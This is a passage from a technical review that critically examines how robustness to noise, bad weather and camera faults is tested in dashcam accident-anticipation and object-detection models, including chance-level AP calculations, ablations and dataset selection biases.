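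CRASH lost more AP on DAD, a harder dataset. Its AP fell from 67.2 on clean features to 65.8 with noise of standard deviation 0.1 and 63.4 with noise of standard deviation 0.2. Its mTTA barely changed, at 3.02, 3.05 and 2.96 seconds respectively.

### Noise in the network's own parameters

The lowest score in *SECURE* came from a separate test in which Wang and colleagues left the input clean and added noise to the parameters of CRASH's second recurrent layer, which carries memory from frame to frame. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 lowered AP only to 64.4 on DAD and 98.9 on CCD, but a standard deviation of 0.2 lowered it to 44.7 and 69.3.

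Bad weather and sensor faults don't alter a network's parameters, so the 44.7 isn't evidence about either. The test has some bearing on safety because corrupted memory in the car's computer could alter them. The noise was also very strong. Recurrent layers with a few hundred units usually start training with parameters smaller than 0.1, so noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 may exceed many of the values it disturbs.

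The test also illustrates why a high mTTA means little without high precision. AP on DAD fell from 67.2 to 44.7, while mTTA rose from 3.02 to 3.12 seconds.

### How much of the skill was lost

How much ROAR's three-point drop in AP matters depends on what a model that guesses at random would score. Liu, Guan and colleagues and Liu, Rao and colleagues both describe A3D as 1,087 accident clips and 114 normal ones, which gives a chance AP of 1,087/1,201, or about 90.5. ROAR's clean score of 95.3 is therefore only 4.8 points above chance, and its score of 92.3 under the strongest noise is 1.8 points above. The noise removed about 60% of the model's margin over chance.

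The same calculation works for the other results:

share of margin lost = (clean AP − noisy AP) / (clean AP − chance AP)

| Model and dataset | Noise | Clean AP | Noisy AP | Chance AP | Margin lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROAR, A3D | Gaussian, variance 20 | 95.3 | 92.3 | 90.5 | 63% |
| Predict and Resist, A3D | Gaussian, σ = 20 | 95.7 | 92.9 | 90.5 | 54% |
| Predict and Resist, A3D | impulse, 50% | 95.7 | 91.6 | 90.5 | 79% |
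| Predict and Resist, CCD | Gaussian, σ = 20 | 99.8 | 91.6 | 33.3 | 12% |
| Predict and Resist, CCD | impulse, 50% | 99.8 | 98.0 | 33.3 | 3% |
| CRASH, DAD | Gaussian on features, σ = 0.2 | 67.2 | 63.4 | 35.4 | 12% |
| CRASH, CCD | Gaussian on features, σ = 0.2 | 99.5 | 99.2 | 33.3 | under 1% |

Gaussian noise lowered the Predict and Resist model's raw score by 8.2 points on CCD and 2.8 points on A3D. But the model's advantage over chance was small on A3D, and the noise removed half of it, a larger share than on CCD.

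An experiment by Liu, Rao and colleagues directly confirms the chance level for CCD. They trained one version of their model without its main loss function, and it scored exactly 33.3 with an mTTA of 5.00 seconds, the full length of a clip. A model that raised the alarm in the first frame of every clip would get the same figures. The 5.00 seconds can't be a literal warning time, because the collisions in CCD start at random points in the last two seconds of a clip, so mTTA is safer to read as a relative measure on this dataset.

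Vipulananthan and Chitraranjan point out that CCD's accident clips and normal clips differ in video quality, which makes them trivial to tell apart. A model that relied on this difference could keep a near-perfect AP under mild noise without following the traffic. The steep drop between σ = 10 and σ = 20 might then occur because the stronger noise hides the difference in quality.

### The A3D test set

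The 60% figure for ROAR assumes that the test set has the same mix of accident and normal clips as the whole dataset. Liu, Guan and colleagues used 961 clips for training and 240 for testing, but they don't give the number of accidents in each part. With the same mix, the test set would hold about 217 accident clips and 23 normal ones. A random split would usually put between 15 and 31 normal clips in the test set, and the 60% figure changes a good deal across that range.

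| Normal clips among 240 | Chance AP | ROAR's margin, clean | ROAR's margin, variance 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 93.8 | 1.6 | −1.5 |
| 23 | 90.4 | 4.9 | 1.9 |
| 31 | 87.1 | 8.2 | 5.2 |

With 31 normal clips, the noise removed a little over a third of ROAR's margin. With 15, the noisy model did worse than guessing.

Having so few normal clips also makes the scores unstable. Suppose a model ranks all 217 accident clips above all 23 normal ones, which gives an AP of 100. If one normal clip then moves to the top of the ranking, precision is 1/2 at the first accident clip, 2/3 at the second, 3/4 at the third and so on. The average over all 217 is 97.7. This drop of 2.3 points from a single clip is equal to most of the fall that ROAR showed under its strongest noise. One or two clips could easily cause differences of a few tenths of a point between noise levels.

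The papers disagree on what A3D contains. *Domain-Enhanced Dual-Branch Model for Efficient and Interpretable Accident Anticipation* (Guan, Liao and colleagues, 2025) describes A3D as 1,500 accident videos, with negative examples cut from the parts where no accident is happening. The paper doesn't give the number of negatives, so readers can't calculate chance AP. The version described earlier has 587 accident clips. Yet *ROAR*, *Predict and Resist* and Guan and colleagues list largely identical A3D scores for older models, which suggests that researchers copy these figures from one paper to the next without checking that the test sets match.

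Liu, Guan and colleagues warn that when more than 90% of clips contain accidents, a model can learn to predict an accident almost every time. They adjusted the training to discourage this, but still evaluated the model by AP, which rewards this behavior.

### Whether the noise went into the video or the stored features

Noise in the pixels can disturb both the object detector and VGG-16, whereas noise in stored feature vectors is added after both have run on the clean video. Every road user the detector found is still in the data, in the right box, so this second kind of test can't show what happens when the detector misses a vehicle in fog.

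Of the three noise studies, only *SECURE* specifies where the noise is added, and it does so with a formula. Wang and colleagues add it to each frame's feature vector, and only during testing.

It is unclear whether the ROAR experiments added noise to the video frames or to the feature vectors extracted from them. Liu, Guan and colleagues write of adding noise to the dataset and illustrate this with distorted pictures of a street. But they also explain that their model processes feature vectors because publishers have deleted some of the original videos. They don't name the dataset concerned. If the missing videos included clips from A3D, they could have added noise to the pixels of only part of that dataset. Guan and colleagues, from the same group, state that they used feature files extracted by others for A3D.

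Liu, Rao and colleagues describe their 20% impulse noise as "pixel corruption", which implies they changed the video. They don't confirm this in the main text, and their model, too, works on VGG-16 features.

The noise levels are hard to interpret without knowing the pixel scale. If pixel values run from 0 to 255, ROAR's strongest noise has a standard deviation of under 2% of the range, assuming the variance of 20 is right. A person would barely notice it. The strongest Gaussian noise in *Predict and Resist* comes to 8%, while *RESBev*, the driving-perception study, uses 10% as its mildest level. On this scale, neither team tested anything comparable to a heavy storm. If pixel values instead run from 0 to 1, as in many image programs, the same noise is several times larger than the whole range and would leave nothing of the picture, so an AP in the nineties would be very surprising.

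If the noise went into features, its strength depends on the typical size of those features, which neither paper gives. The noise levels can still be compared with CRASH's, because all three models start from VGG-16. Liu, Rao and colleagues' σ of 20 is a hundred times the 0.2 that lowered CRASH's score on DAD by nearly four points. The datasets and models differ, but a gap that large suggests either that the noise went into pixels or that the model had learned to handle it in training.

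A trained model could remove much of the feature noise by averaging. A CCD clip has 50 frames, each with 4,096 numbers describing the whole picture, or 204,800 numbers in total. If the signs of an accident were spread evenly across all of them, averaging would reduce independent noise by a factor of about 450, from 20 to 0.04. No real model would do that well, but the calculation shows why this test is easier than fog or dirt, whose effects averaging can't remove.

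### Whether the models had seen the noise before

A model trained on clear footage and tested on noisy footage faces a distribution shift, as it would in a car driving through a storm for the first time. If researchers also train the model on noisy footage, the test measures only how much usable information the noise leaves. The difference can be large. In the simulated fog described earlier, training on foggy images made up for most of the lost detections.

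Again, only *SECURE* makes clear whether the model was trained with the noise, since CRASH was not exposed to it until testing. Liu, Guan and colleagues describe their noise as a way to both test and train ROAR, and they call it "augmentation", the usual word for altering training data. They don't state whether one model produced all seven rows of results or they trained a new model for each noise level.

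Liu, Rao and colleagues leave the same question open. Their model's protective modules add Gaussian noise to the features throughout training, so impulse noise is arguably a better test than Gaussian noise because it differs more from the noise used in training.

ROAR's AP was higher at a noise variance of 0.5 than at 0.1, and the Predict and Resist model did worse on A3D at σ = 0.5 (94.3) than at σ = 5 (95.2). A single fixed model should get steadily worse as noise increases, apart from small random variations, so these reversals may be a sign of separate training runs. They could also come from the small number of normal clips. Both papers give one figure for each setting, without repeated runs or error margins, so the cause can't be determined.

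### Comparisons with rival models

Neither *ROAR* nor *Predict and Resist* shows that its model handles noise better than other teams' models. Liu, Guan and colleagues write that ROAR still beats nearly all its competitors when noise is added, but the competitors' scores come from clean data. When the noise is increased to a variance of 20, ROAR's AP of 92.3 only equals the clean-data score that the paper lists for the 2016 model of Chan and colleagues.

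Liu, Rao and colleagues ran the noise test only on their own model and on versions of it with parts removed. Wang and colleagues tested someone else's model, CRASH, but it was also the starting point for their own method. Their results show that CRASH is sensitive to small disturbances, but not whether it is more or less sensitive than DSTA or any other model.

### Lost frames and a half-covered picture

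Guan and colleagues chose faults that look much more like what happens to a real dashcam, and they applied them to the video itself. Their model has no object detector. It turns each whole frame into a VGG-16 vector and also draws on written accident reports. They took one clip that ends in an accident and altered it in four ways:

- They deleted ten frames, or half a second of video, at regular intervals.
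- They halved the resolution.
- They added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 25, about 10% of the range if pixel values run from 0 to 255.
- They covered the right half of the picture, as debris on the lens might.

Halving the resolution made little difference to the predicted probability of a crash, and the noise left it fairly stable. Lost frames and the covered picture raised it, bringing it closer to triggering an alarm. When frames were missing at regular intervals, the probability rose and fell at regular intervals too. Guan and colleagues suggest that the model associates a missing picture with a crash, because a crash can interrupt a dashcam's picture.

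Guan and colleagues conclude that the model can cope with these failures, since it still predicted the accident. But the clip contained an accident, so anything that raised the predicted probability moved the model toward the right answer. A model that treated every interruption as a collision would also have passed. In a clip without an accident, the same reaction would be a false alarm, and a loose cable might cause one every few seconds. They don't report the test on such a clip, which would have been more informative.

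It is also unclear what the model received in place of the lost frames, because the researchers describe deleting frames in one place and an obscured picture in another. If they cut the frames out and joined the remaining parts, the traffic would have jumped forward half a second at each cut, distorting its apparent speed. If they left blank frames, the picture would have gone dark and then returned, hiding the traffic's speed in between. These two faults could have different effects on the model.

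Despite its limits, this is the only one of the four experiments that compares noise with other faults on the same clip, and noise was among the least harmful. If that holds for other clips and models, a noise test would miss the most harmful faults.

### Noise as a substitute for bad weather

CRASH became less accurate on DAD after a small random disturbance, and a model that can't handle this is unlikely to be dependable in a storm. But tolerating Gaussian noise doesn't show that a model can handle fog, because the noise changes in every frame and ignores distance, while fog hides distant vehicles continuously. Liu, Rao and colleagues' argument about collecting weak signals over time also works only when the disturbance changes between frames, as with a flickering fault, and not when dirt covers the same motorcycle in every frame.

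The papers' few examples of real bad conditions are less encouraging than their noise results. In a rainy clip of a busy junction, both tested versions of the Predict and Resist model raised false alarms, although the version with a longer memory raised fewer and shorter ones. In an example from Guan and colleagues, both their model and DSTA failed to predict a distant accident in poor light. These are single clips, and the second accident might have been hard to predict even in daylight, but low light is one of the conditions that Liu, Guan and colleagues meant their noise to represent.

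Simulated weather would be a closer substitute for real weather than artificial noise, and researchers already use it on related driving tasks. *Hidden Hazards* (2026) studies planners, which choose the path a car should follow. In 42 scenes, adding simulated fog changed a collision-free plan into one that ended in a collision. The plan made in fog covered more distance over five seconds in about 90% of those scenes, and the average increase across all 42 was 4.8 metres. The plan also covered more distance in 77% of the 30 scenes where simulated rain led to a collision, and in 92% of the 39 where covering a hazard did.

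These planners tended to keep driving when the image got worse, whereas Guan and colleagues' model moved closer to raising an alarm. The contrast is weaker than it looks, because the percentages cover only scenes that ended in a new collision, and a faster plan is more likely to lead to one. Still, it suggests that a degraded image can affect different systems in opposite ways, which an AP averaged over many clips would not show.

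Simulated weather can also be too simple. *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives formulas for glare, fog, motion blur and dirt on the lens. Its fog blends the picture with a cloudy pattern at an opacity between 0.4 and 0.8. Unlike Gaussian noise, the pattern affects neighbouring pixels similarly. But the formula has no term for distance, so a lorry ten metres ahead fades as much as one a hundred metres away. *Task-Aligned Stability Analysis of Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving Hazard Detection* (2026) applies fog, blur, compression and low light to driving images and measures how much a hazard score changes from its value on the clean image. This would be useful for anticipation too, though a single image can't show whether a warning comes late.

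Researchers could also test directly whether feature noise resembles the effect of weather by running the same frame through VGG-16 with and without fog, subtracting one feature vector from the other, and checking whether the differences look random from frame to frame. *ROAR* and *SECURE* report no such check, and neither does the main text of *Predict and Resist*. The simulated drives of Panwar and colleagues, which exist in clear and foggy versions, would already allow it. The drives contain no crashes yet, but the team is preparing accident scenarios that would let researchers measure how much warning time an anticipation model loses as the fog thickens.

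## Do methods built for robustness work?

ROAR, the Predict and Resist model and SECURE each contain a component meant to protect the model from degraded input. A high score under noise doesn't show that the component works, because the rest of the network or an easy dataset could produce the same score. Researchers can check with an ablation, in which they remove the component and compare the two versions of the model. To support a claim about robustness, they have to test both versions on degraded input.

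### Wavelet features in ROAR

Liu, Guan and colleagues use the Haar wavelet transform, which replaces each pair of neighbouring numbers with their sum and their difference. For the four numbers 5, 3, 2 and 8, the sums are 8 and 10 and the differences are 2 and −6. The transform loses no information, because the original numbers can be recovered from the sums and differences. For the first pair, (8 + 2)/2 = 5 and (8 − 2)/2 = 3.

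Image software removes noise by setting small differences to zero before it reverses the transform, so the pair 5 and 3 would become 4 and 4. This works on photographs because neighbouring pixels usually show the same surface, so a small difference between them is probably noise. ROAR skips this step and keeps every sum and difference, which a GRU combines with the original vector.

Neighbouring numbers also probably have no special relationship in this case. ROAR applies the transform to the VGG-16 vector for the whole frame, and the order of the numbers in that vector is arbitrary, so the 17th is no more closely related to the 18th than to the 3,000th. Liu, Guan and colleagues write that the differences highlight sudden changes that point to an accident, but the transform works within one frame's vector and can't compare one frame with the next.

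On clean A3D clips, removing the wavelet module lowered AP from 95.3 to 92.6 and mTTA from 3.73 to 3.09 seconds. With chance at about 90.5, this is more than half of the model's margin. The researchers also tried different combinations of inputs:

| Input to the model | AP on clean A3D |
|---|---|
| original vector, sums and differences | 95.3 |
| original vector and differences | 94.6 |
| original vector and sums | 93.3 |
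| original vector only | 92.6 |
| sums only | 91.6 |
| differences only | 91.1 |
| sums and differences | 90.5 |

The sums and differences together hold the same information as the original vector, since either can be calculated from the other. Yet one version scored 90.5 and the other 92.6. A gap of about two points can therefore come from the network's layout or from chance in training. The wavelet module's gain of 2.7 points is not much larger, and may come from the extra GRU that combines the inputs. A fair control would have fed that GRU two copies of the original vector.

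Liu, Guan and colleagues tested only the complete ROAR model on noisy input, not the ablated versions, so their results don't show whether wavelets affect how much performance ROAR loses to noise.

### Diffusion denoising in Predict and Resist

A diffusion model learns to repair data that someone has deliberately damaged. Liu, Rao and colleagues apply the idea to feature vectors, once for the whole image and once for the detected road users, in three steps:

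1. Mix random noise into the feature vector F. At the weakest setting, the mixture is 0.9995 times F plus noise with a standard deviation of about 0.03. Stronger settings shrink F further and add more noise.
2. Pass the mixture through a small network with two layers, which outputs a vector of the same length.
3. Multiply this output by 0.15 and add it to the original F.

The last step limits how much the method can repair. Suppose a feature would be 10 on a clear day and a dirty lens lowers it to 4. If the small network worked perfectly and output 10, the result would be 4 + 0.15 × 10 = 5.5. The clear-day result would be 10 + 0.15 × 10 = 11.5, so the gap would still be 6. In general, a perfect repair turns F + e, where e is the error, into 1.15F + e, so the signal grows by 15% and the error stays the same. The network would have to output 40 to bring the damaged feature back to 10.

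The network could learn to do something of that kind, but its training does little to encourage this. Diffusion models usually learn by comparing their output with the undamaged data or with the noise that was mixed in. Liu, Rao and colleagues give a training objective that includes no such comparison. It rewards accident prediction and well-timed alarms, so the small network may just act as an extra layer.

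Unlike the ROAR paper, this paper includes an ablation under noise. It adds Gaussian noise to CCD and tests the model with and without each of the two denoising modules.

| Noise (σ) | Full model | No image denoising | No object denoising | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 99.8 | 99.6 | 99.6 | 99.6 |
| 0.5 | 99.6 | 99.4 | 99.5 | 99.4 |
| 1 | 99.6 | 99.5 | 99.5 | 99.4 |
| 5 | 99.6 | 99.5 | 99.3 | 99.0 |
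| 10 | 98.0 | 98.6 | 98.8 | 98.2 |
| 20 | 91.6 | 92.8 | 91.4 | 91.0 |

Up to σ = 5, the full model leads by a few tenths of a point. At σ = 10, it has the lowest score of the four. At σ = 20, it is 0.6 points ahead of the version without denoising but 1.2 points behind the version that denoises only the road users. Liu, Rao and colleagues suggest that too much denoising may harm badly damaged input.

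The differences are too small to support that explanation or most others. As on A3D, a single misplaced clip can move the score. One normal clip at the top of an otherwise perfect ranking of CCD's 900 test clips would lower AP over clips from 100 to 98.2, three times the effect of both denoising modules at σ = 20. The versions were also trained separately, and two runs of the same design can easily differ by a few tenths. Without repeated runs, the table can't show whether denoising helps a little, harms a little or does nothing.

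A large benefit is unlikely. With neither module, the model still scored 99.0 at σ = 5, so most of its tolerance to noise must come from something else, such as averaging in the recurrent layers or the differences in video quality that make CCD easy. The full model also warned later than the version without denoising in five of the six rows, with an mTTA of 3.43 seconds against 3.89 at σ = 10.

The model also uses memory as a defence, averaging its last several internal states before it decides whether to raise an alarm. It learns to make this decision through reinforcement learning, with larger rewards for correct decisions made early. In the main text, Liu, Rao and colleagues report ablations of this part only on clean clips.

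### Stability training in SECURE

Wang and colleagues leave the structure of the network alone and change how it learns. They start with two copies of the trained CRASH model, freeze one as a reference and continue training the other. Besides the usual accident-prediction objective, the training adds four penalties. Each is the squared difference between two quantities:

- the new model's output and the frozen model's output, for the same clean input;
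- the new model's outputs for the clean input and a slightly altered one;
- the new model's internal features and the frozen model's, for the same clean input;
- the new model's internal features for the clean input and the altered one.

If an alteration moved the predicted probability from 0.40 to 0.55, the squared difference would be 0.0225. Wang and colleagues multiply the output penalties by 50, so this one would add about 1.1 to the training objective, a substantial amount.

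A search procedure called projected gradient descent chooses the alterations by looking for the small change that increases the penalties most. It calculates how the penalties respond to each input number, moves the input a step of 0.002 in the direction that increases them most, and pulls it back if the total change exceeds 0.01. After 20 steps, training adjusts the model to react less to the change the search found.

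Training on worst-case changes limited to 0.01 can protect a model against the much larger random noise in the test, which had a standard deviation of up to 0.2, because deliberately chosen changes add up while random ones mostly cancel. Suppose an output is the sum of 4,096 feature values. Random noise of 0.2 on each value shifts the sum by about 0.2 × √4,096 = 12.8. A worst-case change of 0.01 to each value shifts it by 0.01 × 4,096 ≈ 41, about three times as far.

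Wang and colleagues tested both models on DAD with the same noise:

| Test on DAD | CRASH, AP | SECURE, AP |
|---|---|---|
| clean features | 67.2 | 68.7 |
| noise in features, 0.1 | 65.8 | 68.4 |
| noise in features, 0.2 | 63.4 | 68.3 |
| noise in parameters, 0.1 | 64.4 | 68.2 |
| noise in parameters, 0.2 | 44.7 | 57.6 |

Feature noise of 0.2 lowered SECURE's AP by less than half a point. On CCD, where AP can change little, the benefit was in warning time. The noise that shortened CRASH's mTTA by more than half a second shortened SECURE's by only 0.1 seconds.

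This component has the best evidence of the three because, under the same noise, the model scores several points higher with it than without it on both datasets. SECURE was already 1.5 points better on clean DAD features, so about 3.5 of the 4.9 points gained at noise 0.2 are added stability.

Adding the penalties one at a time raised AP under that noise from 63.4 to 63.5, 64.8, 65.3 and 68.3. The last penalty, on changes in the internal features, contributed the most. But Wang and colleagues added the penalties in only one order, so this penalty might do nearly as well alone, or might depend on the others. The row without any penalties has exactly the same score as the original CRASH. Training CRASH for longer without penalties would have shown how much of the gain came from the extra training.

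SECURE protects against small changes to the feature vectors. The experiments do not show how far fog or a wet windscreen moves these vectors, or what happens when the detector misses a vehicle. Wang and colleagues list changes in lighting and irregular timing between frames among the disturbances that concern them, but they tested neither.

### Bad weather in the training data

BADAS takes a more direct approach and trains on video with simulated rain. Goldshmidt and colleagues alter clips at random with ten standard image operations. Each clip has a 20% chance of rain, 20% of snow, 20% of added shadow and 30% of motion blur. The other operations change brightness, contrast, colour and sharpness. If the operations are applied independently, 36% of clips get rain or snow and only about 2% stay unaltered. None of the operations simulates fog, drops on the glass or missing frames.

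The alterations raised validation AP from 0.922 to 0.931. The gain was larger, from 0.924 to 0.939, when accident clips also appeared twice as often in training. Unlike the three components above, this method can change every layer of the network, because BADAS trains them all.

The improvement of 0.009 was measured on a mixed set of clips, and the paper has no separate score for bad weather, so performance in rain may have improved a lot or not at all. The researchers also switched all ten operations on or off together, which leaves the contribution of the rain operation unknown. Some of the gain may have come from ordinary footage, where using altered clips as extra training data tends to help.

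For the 2026 version, Goldshmidt and colleagues searched Nexar's recordings for real clips of rain, snow and fog and added them to the training set. They compared the two generations on separate groups of clips, using F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall at one alarm threshold. F1 rose from 0.868 to 0.961 in rain and from 0.958 to 1.000 in snow. The older model already scored 1.000 in fog. Both models caught 94.6% of rain events in advance, so the improvement in rain probably came from fewer false alarms.

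The larger training set may explain the higher weather scores that Goldshmidt and colleagues credit to the added weather clips. The set grew from 40,000 to 178,500 videos, and scores rose at least as much in groups unrelated to weather, from 0.803 to 0.973 at intersections and from 0.807 to 1.000 for collisions with infrastructure. Separating the two causes would require training a model on the same number of videos without the weather clips.

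Object detection offers more evidence that weather in the training data helps. In *Object detection in adverse weather conditions for autonomous vehicles using Instruct Pix2Pix*, Gurbindo, Brando and colleagues (2025) used an image-editing model to add weather to training pictures. They report that the resulting detectors were more robust both in a driving simulator and on real images from BDD100K and ACDC. Adapting a detector to bad weather doesn't always help, though. Taylor and colleagues tested a detector that others had adapted to fog, and its AP on real foggy photographs was 20.4, slightly below the 21.4 of the detector they compared it with.

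### A separate threshold for each kind of weather

It takes less work to leave the trained network as it is and change only the score threshold above which it reports a detection. Taylor and colleagues did this with YOLOv8x, a general object detector. They used a method called conformal risk control to choose a threshold meant to keep the share of missed objects at or below 20% in any weather.

For each kind of weather, the method takes n labelled images and finds the average share of objects missed, R, at every possible threshold. It then picks the highest threshold that satisfies

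n/(n + 1) · R + 1/(n + 1) ≤ 0.2

The added term is a safety margin for small samples. R may be at most 0.192 with 99 images and 0.158 with 19. If future images come from the same mix as the labelled ones, the expected share of missed objects is at most 20%.

Taylor and colleagues tested this on DAWN, a set of real traffic photographs taken in fog, rain, snow and sandstorms. With a single threshold for all four conditions, the detector missed 25.1% of objects in fog. With a separate threshold for each condition, it missed 18.8% to 19.4% of objects in every condition and produced 1.6 to 6.2 false boxes per image. At night on BDD100K, meeting the same target meant accepting dozens of false boxes per image, as described earlier.

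So the method achieves the promised miss rate, but it doesn't make the detector any better at telling a car from fog. Taylor and colleagues checked this by combining misses and false boxes into one penalty, with each miss counting as much as a chosen number of false boxes. The penalty with separate thresholds for each kind of weather was 0.98 to 1.03 times the penalty with a single threshold, which is no improvement. Lowering a threshold also can't recover an object that the detector never proposes. Between 11% and 18% of objects got no matching box even at a minimum score of 0.001, so a target miss rate of 10% can't be met.

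A car would also have to identify the weather. The camera-based weather estimators that Taylor and colleagues tried did not reliably detect fog, the condition in which the single threshold failed. They have since switched to a rule that needs no weather label. It estimates the probability that each box is real and keeps the box if this exceeds 1/(1 + λ), where λ is the number of false boxes a user would accept to avoid one miss. At λ = 10, the cut-off is 9.1%. In DAWN's fog images, however, 17% of the boxes with estimates near this cut-off were real, so the estimates were too low.

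An anticipation model could, in principle, use a separate alarm threshold for each kind of weather in the same way. Goldshmidt and colleagues used a single threshold of 0.75 for all their groups, including rain, snow and fog. Setting one for fog would require foggy accident clips, which are much harder to collect than foggy photographs with cars in them. With 19 such clips and a target of missing at most 20%, the model could miss three accidents, and adding or removing one clip could change the threshold considerably. A fog threshold set this way would also give false alarms to a driver who already has trouble seeing the road.

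### Restoring the picture first

Restoration software tries to turn a foggy or rainy picture back into a clear one before the detector sees it. For fog, the physics suggests a direct method. Rearranging Koschmieder's law gives the clear-air brightness J from the recorded brightness I:

J = (I − A(1 − t)) / t

Here A is the brightness of the fog and t is the share of light that gets through. The formula divides by t, which is 0.05 at the visibility distance, so there it multiplies every error in I by 20, including camera noise and the rounding of brightness to whole numbers. Newer programs are neural networks trained on pairs of foggy and clear pictures. They produce cleaner results, but where the fog has removed detail, they can only fill in what such scenes usually look like.

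The most detailed comparison of image restoration with fog training comes from research on detecting drones. In *A Task-Driven Evaluation of UAV Detection and Tracking under Synthetic Fog*, Pouladi, Ahsani and colleagues (2026) added five strengths of fog to clear photographs and videos of small drones. They trained detectors on clear images, foggy images, or a mixture of both, then tested each with and without DehazeFormer, the best of four restoration programs they tried. Restoration consistently helped detectors trained only on clear images, but it made little difference to those trained on fog and sometimes made their results worse.

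The table shows results for one of their videos in the thickest fog. The score is 1 minus the number of errors (misses, false detections and swapped identities) per true object, so a perfect score is 1.

| Detector | Training images | Foggy video | Restored video |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO11n | clear only | 0.00 | 0.28 |
| YOLO11n | half foggy | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| YOLO11n | all foggy | 0.58 | 0.49 |
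| YOLO11s | clear only | 0.00 | 0.64 |
| YOLO11s | half foggy | 0.58 | 0.11 |
| YOLO11s | all foggy | 0.77 | 0.76 |

In the third-to-last row, restoration let a detector that had found nothing detect the drone. When half of the same detector's training images were foggy, restoration ruined a usable result. The test used a single video, and the sky is an easier background than a street. Still, tracking an object from frame to frame is close to what anticipation requires, and good-looking images did not guarantee good tracking. On another drone dataset, DehazeFormer's output in the thickest fog scored 0.95 for similarity to the clear original, where 1 is identical.

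Results on road scenes are similar. In Panwar and colleagues' simulated drives, restoration recovered at most half of the lost accuracy, and training on fog recovered more. Gupta and colleagues compared the two approaches in 2024 and found that restored images did not necessarily give the best detection, according to *Task-Sensitive Geometry of Representation Transfer for Object Detection under Image Degradation* (2026). One reason, according to *Salient Object Detection in Complex Weather Conditions via Noise Indicators* (2025), is that restoration may alter the features a detector relies on.

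Papers that present a new restoration program tend to report more positive results. *ADAM-Dehaze* (2025) reports a mean AP of 0.57 on real hazy photographs, higher than that of the programs it was compared with. *Unifying Physically-Informed Weather Priors in A Single Model for Image Restoration* (2026) describes an evaluation with detectors trained on clear images. Restoration can help these detectors most, so a good result with them doesn't show that restoration would beat a detector trained on bad weather.

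Restoration may work better when the restoration program is trained together with the detector. Image-adaptive YOLO (2022) predicts how much to defog, sharpen and recolour each picture, and is trained only to improve detection. Taylor and colleagues list its score on real haze as 37.1, against 30.8 for the same detector trained on the same data without these filters. Restoring each dashcam frame separately also risks adding flicker that can delay an alarm, because the program may sharpen a distant car in one frame and smooth it away in the next.

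### Which claims the tests cover

The table sets each method's purpose beside the conditions in which researchers compared results with and without it.

| Method | Meant to handle | Compared with and without it on | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wavelets (ROAR) | sensor faults, fog, heavy rain | clean clips only | no evidence on robustness |
| Diffusion denoising (Predict and Resist) | rain, glare, dirt, blur | Gaussian noise | differences too small to interpret |
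| Stability training (SECURE) | sensor noise, changes in lighting, irregular timing | random noise in features and parameters | clear gain |
| Simulated weather in training (BADAS) | varied weather and lighting | a mixed validation set | small overall gain, none shown for weather |
| Thresholds for each kind of weather | fog, rain, snow, sand, night | real photographs of these conditions | keeps the miss rate, adds false boxes |
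| Image restoration | fog and other weather | simulated fog and real haze | helps detectors that have not trained on fog |

Only the methods in the last two rows were tested on the problem they were built to solve, and both detect objects rather than predict collisions. Among the anticipation methods, SECURE has a convincing result for sensor noise but none for weather. None of the three models tested with noise was tested with lost frames, although Guan and colleagues had found that lost frames push a model towards a false alarm.

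Training on degraded footage has the best record in detection, but Predict and Resist, ROAR and SECURE can't make full use of it because their detector and VGG-16 features stay fixed. BADAS doesn't have this limit, and its makers already have the rain, snow and fog clips to test it.

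## How the standard datasets were assembled and what they leave out

In the ROAR paper, Liu and colleagues argue that published scores are too optimistic because many accident datasets come from "highly controlled conditions". Their only citation for this is a paper on driver attention by the team behind DADA-2000. That is an odd choice, because Fang and colleagues built DADA-2000 by downloading about three million frames of crash footage from YouTube, Youku, Bilibili and other public video sites, with no control over the weather, the road or the camera. Later in the paper, Liu and colleagues more accurately describe DAD, CCD and A3D as real traffic "with varying levels of noise and sensor imperfections".

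They are right that scores on these datasets are too optimistic, but their explanation is weaker. The scores are too high mostly because of how researchers chose, cut and labelled real footage. Some of those choices affect how much bad weather the datasets contain, while others would inflate scores even in clear weather.

### Rain, snow and darkness in the clips

Every dataset whose recording conditions are described includes some footage shot in bad conditions. Bao and colleagues had annotators mark rain, snow and darkness in CCD's accident videos. Moura and colleagues show Nexar clips with reflections, motion blur, fog and lens flare. According to *Real-time Accident Anticipation for Autonomous Driving Through Monocular Depth-Enhanced 3D Modeling* (2024), the A3D videos cover different weather and times of day.

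How far anyone can test a model on these conditions separately depends on the labels.

| Dataset | Labels for weather and light | Notes |
|---|---|---|
| DAD | none | – |
| CCD | rainy, snowy or good weather; day or night | no category for fog |
| A3D | none from its makers | the MM-AU team added attribute labels later |
| DoTA | none from its makers | the MM-AU team added attribute labels later |
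| DADA-2000 | scene attributes | – |
| Nexar | weather, light and type of road | clear skies and normal light are the most common |

CCD and Nexar have no labels for dirty lenses, camera faults or roadworks, three of the problems that Liu and colleagues list or simulate. DAD has no weather labels, so researchers would have to watch and label its clips before they could calculate a score for rain. In CCD, Bao and colleagues' weather labels cover only the accident videos, so the same test would need labels for the normal clips from BDD100K, the dataset those clips came from.

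CCD has weather labels, but the papers on ROAR, DSTA and the Predict and Resist model give one AP for the whole dataset, which can hide poor performance in rain. CCD's test set has 300 accident clips and 600 normal ones. If 30 of the accidents happened in rain, and a model ranked 15 of those below every normal clip but every other accident above them, its AP would still be 96.6.

### Which clips never got in

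Nexar's dataset, which Liu and colleagues didn't use, best supports their claim. Nexar's annotators reviewed hundreds of thousands of recordings. Moura and colleagues then kept only those where the file was uncorrupted, the collision or near-collision was visible in the video, and at least two annotators agreed on the weather, the light and the type of scene.

These are sensible rules for a clean dataset, but each one removes some of the footage that a robustness test needs. A failing camera produces corrupted files. Thick fog, glare and a dirty windscreen hide collisions. Annotators are most likely to disagree about the weather in borderline conditions such as drizzle or haze. Moura and colleagues don't report how many clips each rule excluded, so the size of the effect is unknown. People who upload to YouTube probably filter footage in a similar way, since few of them post clips in which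 the crash isn't visible.

Nexar's test set includes clips ending 1.0 or 1.5 seconds before the event only if annotators could already recognise the danger at that point. If half of the 568 source videos are positive, as in the training set, cutting those 284 videos at all three warning times would have produced 852 positive clips, 568 of them at the two longer times. The test set has 672 positive clips, so the rule removed about 180, or roughly a third of the possible clips at the longer times. Many of these were presumably sudden events that nobody could have foreseen in any weather. But fog and glare also delay the moment when danger becomes visible, and the rule removes those cases too. A model's AP at 1.5 seconds therefore covers only accidents whose danger was recognisable at least 1.5 seconds ahead.

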